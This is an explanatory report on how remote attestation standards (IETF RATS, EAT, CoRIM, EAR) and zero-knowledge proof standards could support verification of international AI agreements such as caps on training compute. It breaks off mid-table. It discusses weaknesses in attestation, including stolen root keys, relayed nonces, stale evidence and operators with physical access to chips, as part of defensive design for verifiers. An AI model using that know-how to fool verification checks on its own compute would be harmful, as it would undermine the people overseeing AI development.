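# Attestation and zero-knowledge standards bodies as infrastructure for AI verification

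## Verification regimes, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

A verification regime consists of the rules, institution and technical means by which the parties to an agreement check one another's compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs one for civilian nuclear material. No comparable regime exists for artificial intelligence (AI), but engineers in commercial computing have worked for years on the related problem of giving a distant party good grounds to believe a fact about a machine's hardware, software or calculations. The remote attestation working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the Confidential Computing Consortium and ZKProof publish open material on that problem. A regime for AI agreements might be able to reuse their work.

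### Proving that a training run stayed within a limit

Suppose two states agree to cap the training of any AI model at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up training. A developer in one state declares that its newest model stayed under the cap, and the other state wants proof. The developer refuses to show the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves), its code or its data, since a rival could copy them. In the terms used here, the developer is the declaring party, and the body that checks its claim for the regime is the inspectorate.

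The literature often uses limits of this kind as an example. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) treat unauthorised data centres and training runs above an agreed threshold as the two violations that a regime should be able to detect. They put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations.

The declared total is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. Ten thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second will perform roughly 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. To check the claim, the inspectorate needs to know how many chips took part, for how long, at what rate and on which program. It also needs some assurance that the developer did not continue the same run on other chips, and it can learn all of this without seeing the model's weights.

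Human inspectors are poorly suited to verification that must protect secrets, because they remember what they see. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it will release only the agreed result. The inspecting side may also need secrecy. A test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons contains some of that knowledge, and a developer who sees the questions beforehand can train the model to answer them.

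### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a machine sends a distant party signed information about its hardware and software. This is often used with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, TEEs encrypt data before storing it in memory and decrypt it only when it is needed for a computation. This family of technologies is called confidential computing.

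In the training example, the two states might first agree on a small metering program that runs inside the TEE and counts operations. The inspectorate then sends the machine a random number that it has never used before. The machine computes a measurement of the firmware and software it has loaded, which is a hash, a short string that changes unpredictably if even one byte of that code changes. It signs the measurement and the random number together, using a key stored inside the chip. Because the random number is new, the developer cannot replay an answer recorded earlier, when the machine was running the agreed program.

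When the inspectorate's software receives the answer, it checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's root key, the signing key on which trust in the chip's attestations ultimately depends. It then compares the measurement with the reference values, the measurements that approved hardware and software should produce. If both checks succeed, the inspectorate has grounds to accept the meter's readings. If either fails, the inspectorate rejects them and asks for an explanation.

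The standards name each part of this exchange. The machine is the attester, and its signed claims are evidence. The manufacturer's statement vouching for the chip is an endorsement. An attestation verifier appraises the evidence under an appraisal policy, the rules for what is acceptable, and issues an attestation result. Whoever acts on that result is the relying party, here the inspectorate.

A matching measurement identifies the program but does not show that it works correctly. A meter that miscounts will still match its reference value, so the parties have to read the meter's source code and confirm that the compiled program comes from it.

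### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard teaching example, a colour-blind person has a red ball and a green ball that she cannot tell apart. A friend wants to convince her that the colours differ without saying which ball is which. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can always answer correctly. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

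Cryptographers require three properties of such a protocol. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces an honest proof verifier, the party or program that checks the proof. Soundness means that a dishonest prover with a false statement succeeds only with negligible probability, which in the example halves with every round. Zero knowledge means that a simulator that knows only the public statement can produce records of the conversation that nobody can distinguish from real ones. The colour-blind person could write such a record herself, since she already knows when she swapped the balls, so the conversation taught her nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

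For the training run, let *w* be the complete secret record of the run and let *c* be a commitment to it, a short value that fixes the record without revealing it. The proof statement, the exact mathematical relation that the proof shows to hold, could then be:

Commit(*w*, *r*) = *c* and operations(*w*) ≤ 10²⁶,

where *r* is a secret random number that helps to hide *w*. The inspectorate sees *c*, the limit and the proof. Plain soundness is too weak for this purpose. A commitment is much shorter than the record, so many different records correspond to the same *c*, and one of them may well satisfy the limit even though nobody could ever find it. The regime would need a stronger property called knowledge soundness, under which a prover can succeed only if it actually knows a suitable record.

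### What each method asks the parties to trust

Attestation depends on the chip and on the company that made it. The TEE's isolation has to hold, the signing keys have to stay secret, and the manufacturer has to vouch only for genuine chips. If someone steals the root key, or a government orders the manufacturer to endorse a doctored chip, the resulting evidence will still look valid.

Opinions on the hardware's security depend a good deal on the attacker being considered. RAND repeats a claim by Vaultody, a custodian of digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". That is a vendor's view, and Harack is much more cautious. He considers confidential computing probably adequate for commercial models, and cites a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected one another's code and then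 ran it on private data. But he also observes that the industry never designed these products to withstand a great power, and that it might be foolhardy to assume they would hold if the United States or China tried hard to break them. That is the relevant threat for an agreement between those two states, especially since the declaring party would have the machines in its own building.

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip, but it does rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, correct verifier code and a proof statement that captures what the parties meant. These can also fail. Anthropic has reported theoretical flaws in the encryption underlying standards for protection against quantum computers, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which cites Politico. Whether such flaws would affect a given proof system depends on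 its assumptions. Attestation faces a similar risk, because its signatures depend on similar mathematics.

The more serious limitation of a proof is that it concerns numbers and does not by itself connect them to the physical world. A developer could commit to an invented record and prove true things about it. Attestation can help, since chips could sign commitments to their work while they run, and the developer could later prove facts about the committed record. Harack proposes a related design in which hardware generates the commitments and a neutral data centre, overseen by both sides, later runs the checks in private. Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they make a serious effort. One of their schemes would require new narrow-purpose hardware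 in the data centres and a facility that both sides have verified.

Neither attestation nor zero-knowledge proofs will find an undeclared chip. This matters because Wasil and colleagues define verification as the ability to detect non-compliance, and they assume that a violator is actively hiding. Five of their ten methods, including satellite imagery, energy monitoring and customs data, need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Three involve inspections, and only two, location tracking and automatic reporting by chips, depend on special hardware. However, they add that data-centre inspections would probably need chips with activity logs to reveal unauthorised training. Attestation and proofs would therefore mainly check declared machines, and verifiers would need other methods to find undeclared ones.

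### Three meanings of "verifier"

"Verifier" means something different in each of the fields involved, so a sentence that is correct in one field can mislead readers in another.

| Field | What "verifier" means there | Term used here | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | The service that appraises a machine's evidence | Attestation verifier | Attester |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The party or program that checks a proof | Proof verifier | Prover |
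| Arms control | The state or body that checks another's compliance | Inspectorate | Declaring party |

Harack uses "Prover" and "Verifier" in the arms-control sense, although both are also terms in zero-knowledge proofs. Attestation also has verifiers, which chip manufacturers and cloud companies operate for their customers, so "the verifier accepted the evidence" could mean that a company based in one of the rival states accepted it. An inspectorate might reasonably want to run the appraisal itself.

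Here, "attestation" always means remote attestation. RAND uses the word more loosely, for assurances about an AI model's performance, fairness or transparency, including documents that companies prepare for regulators.

### Specifications, code and scrutiny

The three bodies and the companies around them produce several kinds of material, which offer different degrees of assurance. A specification defines what a product must do, such as how to format and sign an evidence message. A reference implementation is code published to show how a specification works and to test other code against. A conformance test gives a product fixed inputs and compares its outputs with the required ones.

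An audit goes further, with outside reviewers searching one version of a design or program for flaws within an agreed scope. Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product has met published criteria.

A product could pass every conformance test and still leak its signing key through variations in power consumption, because the tests check only outputs. An audit might find the leak, but its findings apply only to the version reviewed, and the next release may differ. If a certificate's criteria cover only attackers without physical access to the machine, it is of limited use to a regime in which the suspected party owns the machine.

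The IETF is an open organisation that develops technical standards for the internet. Its Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (RATS) working group defines the roles and message formats for attestation. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the nonprofit Linux Foundation, hosts open-source projects and publishes explanatory papers. Its members include chip manufacturers and cloud providers. ZKProof is an initiative of academic and industrial cryptographers that has worked since 2018 towards common standards for zero-knowledge proofs, mainly through workshops and a shared reference document.

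### AI agreements in late 2026

By early December 2026 the main governments and companies had announced several understandings on AI, none with published terms for technical verification. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Donald Trump announced "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could report no details of their content or timing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement included that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained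 how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is a voluntary, single-page document, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It provides for independent external auditors but establishes no common auditor or single testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have asked for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The Straits Times also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, who considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

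### The case for reuse

If Chan is right, there is time to prepare, and the estimate by Harack and colleagues suggests that a regime would need it. An inspectorate that started from nothing would have to write message formats, code and tests, and then persuade rival states that none of these favoured their author. Reuse could shorten both tasks, because the three bodies work largely in the open and engineers in many countries already know the results. The argument for it has four premises:

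1. The specifications can express the claims that the regime needs. A format that identifies a chip's firmware may have no field for the number of operations in a training run. The regime could add such a field through an extension, or write a profile, a document that narrows a general standard to the options required for one use. The premise weakens as the list of additions grows.
2. Usable code exists, and all parties can inspect it. This has to include the firmware inside the chips, since an open program gives little comfort if it depends on a closed one underneath.
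3. Independent scrutiny supports the code. The reviewers should have no stake in the outcome, and they should have considered an attacker with the resources of a state and physical possession of the machine.
4. No party can control the system against the others. Control might come from votes in a standards body or from the right to approve changes to the code. It might also come from possession of the root keys.

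A regime could fix a gap in the first premise with more drafting, a gap in the second with more programming, and a gap in the third with money and qualified reviewers. A gap in the fourth is harder to fix from the outside, because a state that suspects its rival of controlling the root keys has little reason to believe the evidence, however well the rest of the system works.

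## The IETF specifications for remote attestation

The case for reuse assumes, first, that existing specifications can express the claims a verification regime needs. For attestation, the main candidates come from the IETF's RATS working group, which has produced a general architecture and a series of accompanying data formats. The architecture was published in 2023, but several of the formats are still drafts.

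### What RFC 9334 is

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the roles, messages and trust relationships of remote attestation. The IETF published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334, part of the numbered Request for Comments series in which internet standards appear. Not every RFC is a standard, and this one has Informational status. It represents the consensus of the IETF community, and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) approved it for publication, but it is not on the standards track.

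RFC 9334 gives engineers common terms and a set of design options. It is neutral about processor types, the content of claims and the protocols that carry them. It defines no message format, so two products could both follow it and still be unable to exchange messages. An agreement that cited only RFC 9334 would therefore settle very little about how the parties' machines communicate. RFC 9334 also notes that nobody can tell how well a system handles the threats it lists without a specific protocol to examine.

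### Roles and messages

Birkholz and colleagues define the architecture's seven roles by the messages each role produces and consumes. An organisation can fill several roles or share one with others. The last column of the table below assigns the roles in the example of a cap on training.

| Role | Consumes | Produces | Possible holder under a training cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | None | Evidence | The server that runs the metering program |
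| Endorser | None | Endorsements | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | None | Reference values | The manufacturer for firmware, the two states for the metering program |
| Owner of the attestation verifier | None | Appraisal policy for evidence | The technical staff of the regime |
| Attestation verifier | Evidence, endorsements, reference values, appraisal policy for evidence | Attestation results | A service that the inspectorate or the manufacturer operates |
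| Owner of the relying party | None | Appraisal policy for attestation results | The parties to the agreement |
| Relying party | Attestation results, appraisal policy for attestation results | None (it acts on the result) | The inspectorate |

Appraisal has two stages, each with its own policy. First, the attestation verifier decides what the evidence shows about the machine. Its policy might require the hash of the metering program to equal a reference value and the firmware's version number to fall within an agreed range. The verifier can also check one claim against another. Then the relying party decides what to do. Its policy might allow 30 days to update a genuine server with old firmware, but treat an unknown metering program as a possible violation.

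The separate policies could be useful to a regime because engineers could maintain the detailed rules for each chip while the parties negotiated the consequences. However, the two policy owners have considerable power, since whoever can change a policy can change the outcome without touching the machine or its evidence.

The RFC's examples are commercial. A network admits a laptop only if its software is in good order, and a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model only to a customer's device that can protect it. In both cases the relying party controls something the attester's owner wants and can refuse access to it. An inspectorate may have nothing comparable to withhold, so the agreement would have to specify a consequence for a failed or missing result.

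### Evidence from layers and from several devices

Inside an attester, an attesting environment collects claims about a target environment. It reads registers, measures code and memory, and signs the resulting claims. The two environments must be isolated from each other, or the target software could forge its own report.

Birkholz and colleagues illustrate layered attestation with a device that has a BIOS (the first code to run) in read-only memory, or ROM, a bootloader that chooses and starts the operating system, and the operating system's kernel. The device starts as follows:

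1. The BIOS measures the bootloader before starting it. It signs that measurement or stores it where the bootloader cannot change it.
2. The bootloader then becomes an attesting environment in its turn. It measures the kernel, signs the measurement and starts the kernel.
3. The device sends evidence with two sets of claims, one about the bootloader and one about the kernel.

No earlier code can measure the ROM, so an endorser, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for it. Such a component is called a root of trust. The kernel can also measure an application, such as the metering program, and add a third set of claims. That measurement is only as reliable as the layers beneath the application, so the attestation verifier needs reference values for all of them.

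In this example each layer measures the next one before starting it. A measurement taken at the start does not reveal code injected a month into a 100-day training run. Evidence can include measurements taken while the machine is running, but only if the hardware and software can take them.

Large machines often contain several attesters. The RFC's example is a carrier-grade router with a chassis and multiple slots, each of which produces evidence about its own start-up. Only the main slot can communicate with the verifier, so it acts as the lead attester. It collects the other slots' evidence over internal links, adds evidence about the layout of the whole router, and sends everything to the verifier. The same arrangement applies to a group of routers that operators manage as one.

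An AI server, with a central processor and several accelerators, could work the same way. The architecture also lets the lead attester appraise the other components itself and pass on only its conclusions, which would save traffic in an ordinary data centre. Under an agreement, though, this appraisal would run on the declaring party's hardware, so an inspectorate would probably prefer the original evidence from each chip.

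### The passport and background-check models

In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to an attestation verifier, receives a signed result and presents it to the relying party. The name compares the attester to a citizen who shows a birth certificate to the passport office and later shows the passport at an immigration desk. The attester can keep the result and present it to several relying parties.

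In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to an attestation verifier and gets the result back directly. An employer does much the same when it asks a university to confirm an applicant's degree. If the relying party and the attestation verifier run on the same machine, they need no protocol between them. One attester can use both models for different purposes.

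For a regime, the choice affects who sees the evidence, which can reveal a great deal about a machine, including weak firmware that an attacker could exploit. The passport model can keep such details from the inspectorate, which sees only the result and so cannot independently check the appraisal. With the background-check model, the inspectorate holds the evidence and could submit it to a second attestation verifier, but the declaring party discloses more.

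Birkholz and colleagues list three ways the passport model can fail. The evidence may not satisfy the attestation verifier's policy, the result may not satisfy the relying party's policy, or the attestation verifier may be unreachable. The last would be awkward for an AI verification regime if the only attestation verifier belonged to a company in one of the rival states, since an outage there would interrupt the checks even if every machine complied.

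The models also affect which formats need standardising. A relying party has to understand attestation results in both models, but it does not have to parse evidence that it only receives or forwards. Although evidence tends to be specific to a manufacturer, results can be manufacturer-neutral, so an inspectorate overseeing several makes of chip could apply one policy to all of them.

### Freshness

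A signature alone does not show when the signer produced the evidence, so old evidence could pass as new. Birkholz and colleagues describe three defences against this.

**Timestamps.** The attester includes a signed time with its claims. The attestation verifier needs a reason to trust the clock that supplies this time, typically an endorsement. Many TEEs can read only a clock outside the protected area, which the machine's operator may be able to change.

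**Nonces.** The random number in the earlier metering example is a nonce. A signature over a nonce must be newer than the nonce, but the other values the attester signs may be old. For example, a machine could measure its firmware when it starts, store the measurement and sign it only when a nonce arrives a week later. The attester is responsible for checking that stored values still hold.

**Epoch identifiers.** A distributor, the only party that needs a clock, periodically sends the same identifier to many machines. The attester includes the latest identifier in its evidence, and the party appraising the evidence checks that the identifier belongs to the current period. It should also accept a few recent identifiers to allow for network delays.

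To question 10,000 chips every hour for 100 days, an inspectorate would have to issue 24 million nonces and track each one until its answer arrived. Hourly epoch identifiers would require only 2,400 values, which all the chips could share, but the parties to the regime would have to agree on who runs the distributor. Nonces can also be combined with timestamps. If a chip has a trustworthy but unsynchronised clock, a nonce exchange can establish how far it is from the correct time, and later messages can then use timestamps.

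No method removes the interval between measuring a machine and using the result. The machine's state may change immediately after it signs, so the parties have to decide how old evidence can be before they stop accepting it. The interval could be longer for a metering program that keeps a protected running total than for a simple check of which program is loaded.

### The trust model

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a choice about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system. Attestation provides information about trustworthiness, but each party must still choose whom to believe. A party records this choice by storing a trust anchor, usually a public key together with limits on what the key's holder may vouch for.

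The relying party, here the inspectorate, stores a trust anchor for the attestation verifier. The attestation verifier usually stores one for the manufacturer, whose endorsements cover every genuine device of a given type. The inspectorate therefore needs a direct trust relationship with only one service, but that service could approve anything if it were compromised. A cautious relying party can first require the attestation verifier to attest to its own hardware and software.

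An attester that sends sensitive evidence also trusts the recipient to keep it confidential, and may ask the recipient to attest first. If both sides insist on this, one of them has to begin with evidence that it can safely show to a party it does not yet trust. Endorsements, reference values and appraisal policies may also help an attacker, so the RFC recommends paying attention to their confidentiality. An AI verification regime could find it difficult to keep its appraisal policies confidential, because rival states are unlikely to accept rules they have not read.

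The architecture's treatment of physical access is especially relevant to arms control. Physical possession makes several attacks possible, so a company may trust a device on its own premises but not an identical one elsewhere. According to the RFC, such a company can narrow its trust by storing the keys of individual devices, or by running its own endorser and vouching only for devices it owns.

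An inspectorate has the opposite problem, because the suspected party owns the building. It could still use the method by recording every chip's key during a visit to a declared data centre and accepting evidence only from those chips. This would make it harder to substitute other chips of the same model, but it would not protect the registered chips from an operator who opens them.

The security of attestation also depends on how the chip gets its signing key at the factory. If the manufacturer generates the key outside the chip and copies it in, the key exists unencrypted at some point, and anyone who sees it can forge evidence. If the chip generates its own key and never releases the secret part, the manufacturer must still ensure that the public key it endorses came from the chip and not from an attacker. The RFC explains these risks but leaves the method for validating signatures, which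 it calls critical to security, outside its scope.

The strongest protection that RFC 9334 describes uses specialised hardware against attackers who open the chip, disturb its power supply or clock, or study its power consumption. The RFC gives these measures as examples of suitable protection and does not set a test that a product has to pass. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) proposes updating RFC 9334 with security guidance, but it is an individual draft that the working group has not adopted.

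### The formats and their status

A machine needs exact formats to take part in remote attestation. The IETF develops these formats as Internet-Drafts, which can change at any time and expire after six months unless replaced. A draft that completes review may become a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the standards track. *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*, the working group's document list, shows considerable change during 2026. By late November, the main formats had the following status.

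| Format | What it carries | Latest version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity Attestation Token (EAT) | Signed claims about a device | RFC 9711, April 2025 | Proposed Standard |
| Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW) | Any attestation message, with a label for its type | RFC 9999, July 2026 | Proposed Standard |
| Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) | Endorsements and reference values | Revision 12, 1 November 2026 | Draft in the group's last call |
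| Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values (CoSERV) | Requests for endorsements and reference values, and the replies | Revision 08, 30 October 2026 | Working group draft |
| EAT Attestation Results (EAR) | Attestation results | Revision 06, 19 November 2026 | Working group draft |

A regime could therefore cite a finished standard for a machine's evidence and for the wrapper around it. The formats for the values that evidence has to match and for the attestation verifier's conclusion may still change. CoRIM is the furthest along of these, but even after a last call, which is the working group's final review, the IESG would still have to approve it.

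**EAT** is a general container for claims about a device. When the IESG approved it, it gave smartphones and network equipment as examples of what a token might describe. A token can use JSON, a human-readable text format, or CBOR, a compact binary format. The standard has fields for an individual device's identity, its hardware class and the nonce, and one token can contain separate claims about several components.

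For software, a related specification describes a "measured component", such as firmware in flash memory or a program loaded at start-up, whose state the attester can sample and usually hash. The IESG has approved it as a Proposed Standard too. It would be suitable for identifying a metering program, but the program's count of operations would need a separate claim.

*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (**CoRIM**; Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) gives manufacturers, distributors and device owners a common way to publish what they know about an attester. Reference values, which a verifier compares with the evidence, describe states that should or should not appear in it. Endorsed values add facts that the evidence does not contain, such as the certification of a firmware module, and may apply only when the attester is in a particular state.

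Several parties can contribute to the description of one machine. A chip manufacturer might publish the hash of its firmware while the two states publish the hash of their metering program. An attestation verifier that follows the CoRIM draft's model validates these inputs, compares them with the evidence and adds the accepted claims to a common record. Each entry identifies who asserted it, so an inspectorate could distinguish a claim by the manufacturer from one by the declaring party. CoRIM also allows more than one signature on a manifest, so both states could sign the agreed reference values and the inspectorate could reject a manifest signed by only one.

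A CoRIM rule can require an exact match, or it can accept any number in a range or any security version at or above a minimum, so the parties do not have to publish a new rule for every acceptable firmware update. This flexibility makes the specification longer. Revision 12 has 163 pages, and one of the group's milestones for March 2026 was to split the document to make it more readable.

Manufacturers can narrow CoRIM through profiles. *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Fossati, 2026) does this for Arm's TEE technology, covering the reference values and keys that an attestation verifier needs. The group's list of related drafts also includes an Intel profile. Two chips could therefore share the general format but need different software to interpret their values.

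*Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values* (Howard, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines CoSERV, which helps an attestation verifier obtain reference values, endorsed values or trust anchors. A query specifies either the characteristics of a machine or the identifier of a known manifest. The reply repeats the query, so the recipient can detect an intermediary that has returned the answer to a different query.

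Because a server contains parts from many suppliers, a query may go to an aggregator that collects their information into one package. The attestation verifier may accept this package without checking it against the original items, which the draft calls shallow trust. It may instead obtain the original items from the suppliers and check the package against them, which is called deep trust. An inspectorate would have good reason to choose deep trust if the aggregator were based in a rival state, but it would then need a trust relationship with each supplier.

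The **Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)** labels a block of data so that the recipient knows whether it is evidence, an endorsement or an attestation result, and which format it uses. It works inside JSON and CBOR messages and in the certificates that secure internet connections. CMW was still a draft in April 2026. The IETF announced its publication as a Proposed Standard that July in *RFC 9999 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)* (2026).

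### An attestation result, field by field

EAR is probably the format an inspectorate would read most often. It is a type of EAT, so one example illustrates both. The token below adapts the examples in *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) to the training cap. It uses the field names from revision 04, with shortened identifiers and invented values, and omits the signature that would protect it.

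```json
{
  "eat_profile": "rats/ear#04",
  "iat": 1796126400,
  "eat_nonce": "q83vEjRWeJA=",
  "ear_verifier_id": {
    "developer": "Inspectorate",
    "build": "appraisal 1.0"
  },
  "ear_status": "contraindicated",
  "submods": {
    "server": {
      "ear_appraisal_policy_ids": ["server-policy-1"],
      "ear_trustworthiness_vector": {
        "hardware": 2,
        "executables": 2,
        "instance-identity": 2
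      },
      "ear_status": "affirming"
    },
    "meter": {
      "ear_appraisal_policy_ids": ["meter-policy-3"],
      "ear_trustworthiness_vector": {
        "executables": 96
      },
      "ear_status": "contraindicated"
    }
  }
}
```

- `eat_profile` identifies the rules for reading the token, here revision 04 of EAR.
- `iat` ("issued at") gives the time of issue in seconds since the start of 1970. This value corresponds to noon UTC on 1 December 2026.
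- `eat_nonce` repeats the number that the inspectorate sent with its request, which shows that the result is new.
- `ear_verifier_id` identifies the developer and version of the software that carried out the appraisal.
- `submods` contains a separate appraisal for each attester, in this case the server and the metering program.
- `ear_trustworthiness_vector` breaks each appraisal down by category. The value 2 is affirming. In the executables category, 96 means that the machine has loaded unauthorised code or configuration into memory.
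- `ear_appraisal_policy_ids` records which policies the attestation verifier applied.
- `ear_status` summarises the outcome in one of four tiers: affirming, warning, contraindicated or none, the last meaning that the attestation verifier makes no claim. A summary may never be better than the worst result beneath it.

The server in this example is genuine and has approved firmware, but the metering program does not match. The overall status is therefore contraindicated, and the inspectorate should not rely on the meter's readings.

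An inspectorate that read only the summary of an EAR could be misled about how recent the evidence is. The top-level nonce shows that the attestation result is fresh, but an attestation verifier could issue a fresh result about old evidence. Each appraisal can also include a nonce for the evidence itself, and the inspectorate would need to check both.

An affirming status can also cover less than it appears to. Fossati and colleagues give the example of an Arm system whose attestation verifier recognises the platform but may have no reference values for the customer's program. The verifier still gives the program's component an affirming status, based only on its identity, and includes no entry for its executable code. The relying party has to complete the appraisal. A regime that accepted "affirming" without checking the categories might approve a genuine chip running an unknown training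 program.

An EAR token can include the original evidence in a CMW, so that an auditor or another attestation verifier can repeat the appraisal. This would be useful in a dispute, but it discloses all the evidence to anyone who receives the token. EAR also allows additional claims, so a regime could include a count of operations once it had defined one.

The draft needs further work. It depends on another unfinished document for its tiers and categories, and in revision 04 the text explaining one example mentions a configuration warning that the example doesn't contain. Veraison, an open-source project for appraising evidence, has nevertheless implemented the format.

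### Gaps between the formats

These formats do not by themselves tie evidence to the connection over which it arrives. Suppose a declaring party has one server that runs the approved program and many that do not. If the inspectorate contacts an unapproved server, that server could pass the nonce to the approved one and return its correctly signed answer. Recording device keys in advance would help. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft as of July 2026, instead describes how to bind evidence cryptographically to a given connection.

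The working group is also developing Epoch Markers, a format for the epoch identifiers described above. The draft reached revision 09 in November. Another draft (IETF, 2026) proposes a common way to state conclusions about a machine's location, whatever method produced the underlying evidence. This could support the chip location tracking that Wasil and colleagues discuss, but the reliability of the result would depend entirely on the method.

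Appraisal policies will remain without a common format for now, because the group's charter places them out of scope.

### Links to the Trusted Computing Group, DMTF and AI accelerators

Many devices already report measurements in formats from other standards bodies. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry organisation, maintains the standard for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a hardware component that stores keys and attests to the integrity of the computer around it. The TCG also maintains the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which gives small devices a cryptographic identity with minimal hardware, and its own Reference Integrity Manifest for signed reference measurements. DMTF, another industry body, publishes the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which lets components inside a computer authenticate one another and report measurements.

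The RATS architecture works with these technologies rather than replacing them. A TPM, for example, can be part of an attesting environment, but another component must supply the measurements it protects. The IETF has also published RFC 9684, a Proposed Standard for requesting evidence from network devices that contain TPMs.

According to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, a draft on Evidence Transformations specifies how to convert DICE and SPDM measurement structures into the internal representation that CoRIM uses. An attestation verifier could then use one procedure to compare evidence from differently designed devices. The conversion has to preserve the original meaning, and the parties would also need to inspect the code that performs it. In late November, the document was still a working group draft, at revision 03.

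AI accelerators are harder in practice, because a manufacturer may use SPDM inside the server, an EAT for the result and a private format in between. Work on common formats is at an early stage. The IETF lists a first working group draft of an EAT profile for trustworthy device assignment, the process by which a protected virtual machine receives a device such as an accelerator. It also lists an individual draft that adapts EAR to servers combining Intel's Trust Domain Extensions, a TEE technology, with a confidential graphics processor. Neither draft shows that accelerators on sale follow these formats. An inspectorate would have to check whether each model does, using the manufacturer's documentation and tests on actual chips.

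The same list contains several individual proposals explicitly about AI. They cover subjects such as loading approved models, issuing receipts for confidential inference (running a finished model) and preventing the extraction of model information. None has training in its title, so a regime limiting training runs would probably have to write its own specifications for them.

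## The specifications for zero-knowledge proofs

Standards for zero-knowledge proofs are less mature than those for attestation. A regime can already cite finished IETF standards for a machine's evidence, but ZKProof listed no approved specification in January 2026. Its two most developed drafts have moved to a research group linked to the IETF, and two other standards bodies are also active in the field.

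### The modules of a general-purpose proof system

A general-purpose proof system can prove the result of any calculation expressed as a set of equations. ZKProof concentrates on one family of these systems, zk-SNARKs, short for zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge. "Succinct" means that the proof is short, and "non-interactive" means that the prover sends it in a single message. An "argument" is sound only against provers with limited computing power. ZKProof divides such a system into five modules, each feeding its output into the next: a constraint system, an optimising system, an interactive oracle proof, polynomial commitments and a compiler that removes the interaction.

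Suppose a prover wants to show that she knows two factors of 91 without revealing 7 and 13. The constraint system expresses this claim as equations. In the simplest "Plonkish" system, named after a proof system called PLONK, the equations form a table. Each row has three values, *a*, *b* and *c*, and five public coefficients, and must satisfy

*q*₁*a* + *q*₂*b* + *q*₃*c* + *q*₄*ab* + *q*₅ = 0.

If *q*₃ is −1, *q*₄ is 1 and the other coefficients are zero, the row requires that *ab* = *c*, which holds when *a* is 7, *b* is 13 and *c* is 91. Further rules can require a value in the table to equal another value in the table or a public number, which is 91 in this example.

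These equations do not yet fully express the claim, because they accept the trivial factors 1 and 91. The arithmetic also takes place modulo a large prime, where every nonzero *a* has some *b* that makes the product 91. Whoever writes the proof statement has to add constraints that keep both factors small and exclude 1. A proof statement for an AI agreement would need the same care on a much larger scale.

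The optimising system rewrites the constraints so that they take less computation to prove, for example by merging rows. The new constraints must have the same solutions as the old ones. Otherwise a prover could satisfy them with values that the original statement excludes.

A completed table may have millions of rows, and the proof verifier should not have to read them all. In an interactive oracle proof, the prover encodes the table's columns as polynomials and expresses the constraints as an equation between polynomials. The proof verifier picks a random point and asks for the polynomials' values there. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if the equation is false, a proof verifier choosing among *p* points will miss the error with probability at most *d*/*p*. With a degree of one million and about 2²⁵⁶ points, that is less than 1 in 2²³⁶.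 The prover also mixes random values into the polynomials so that the few values it sends reveal nothing about the table.

"Oracle" refers to the assumption that the proof verifier receives the true values of polynomials that the prover fixed in advance. In practice, a dishonest prover could see the random point and then invent suitable answers. A polynomial commitment scheme prevents this by requiring the prover to publish a short commitment to each polynomial first, and later prove that every value it gives agrees with the commitment. Finally, the non-interactiveness compiler replaces the verifier's random choices with the output of a hash function, so the prover can produce the whole proof alone.

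### Working groups and drafts

Since 2024, ZKProof has created four working groups, each focused on a particular specification rather than its whole subject. Three of them cover parts of the modular system.

| Module | Task | Position in early 2026 |
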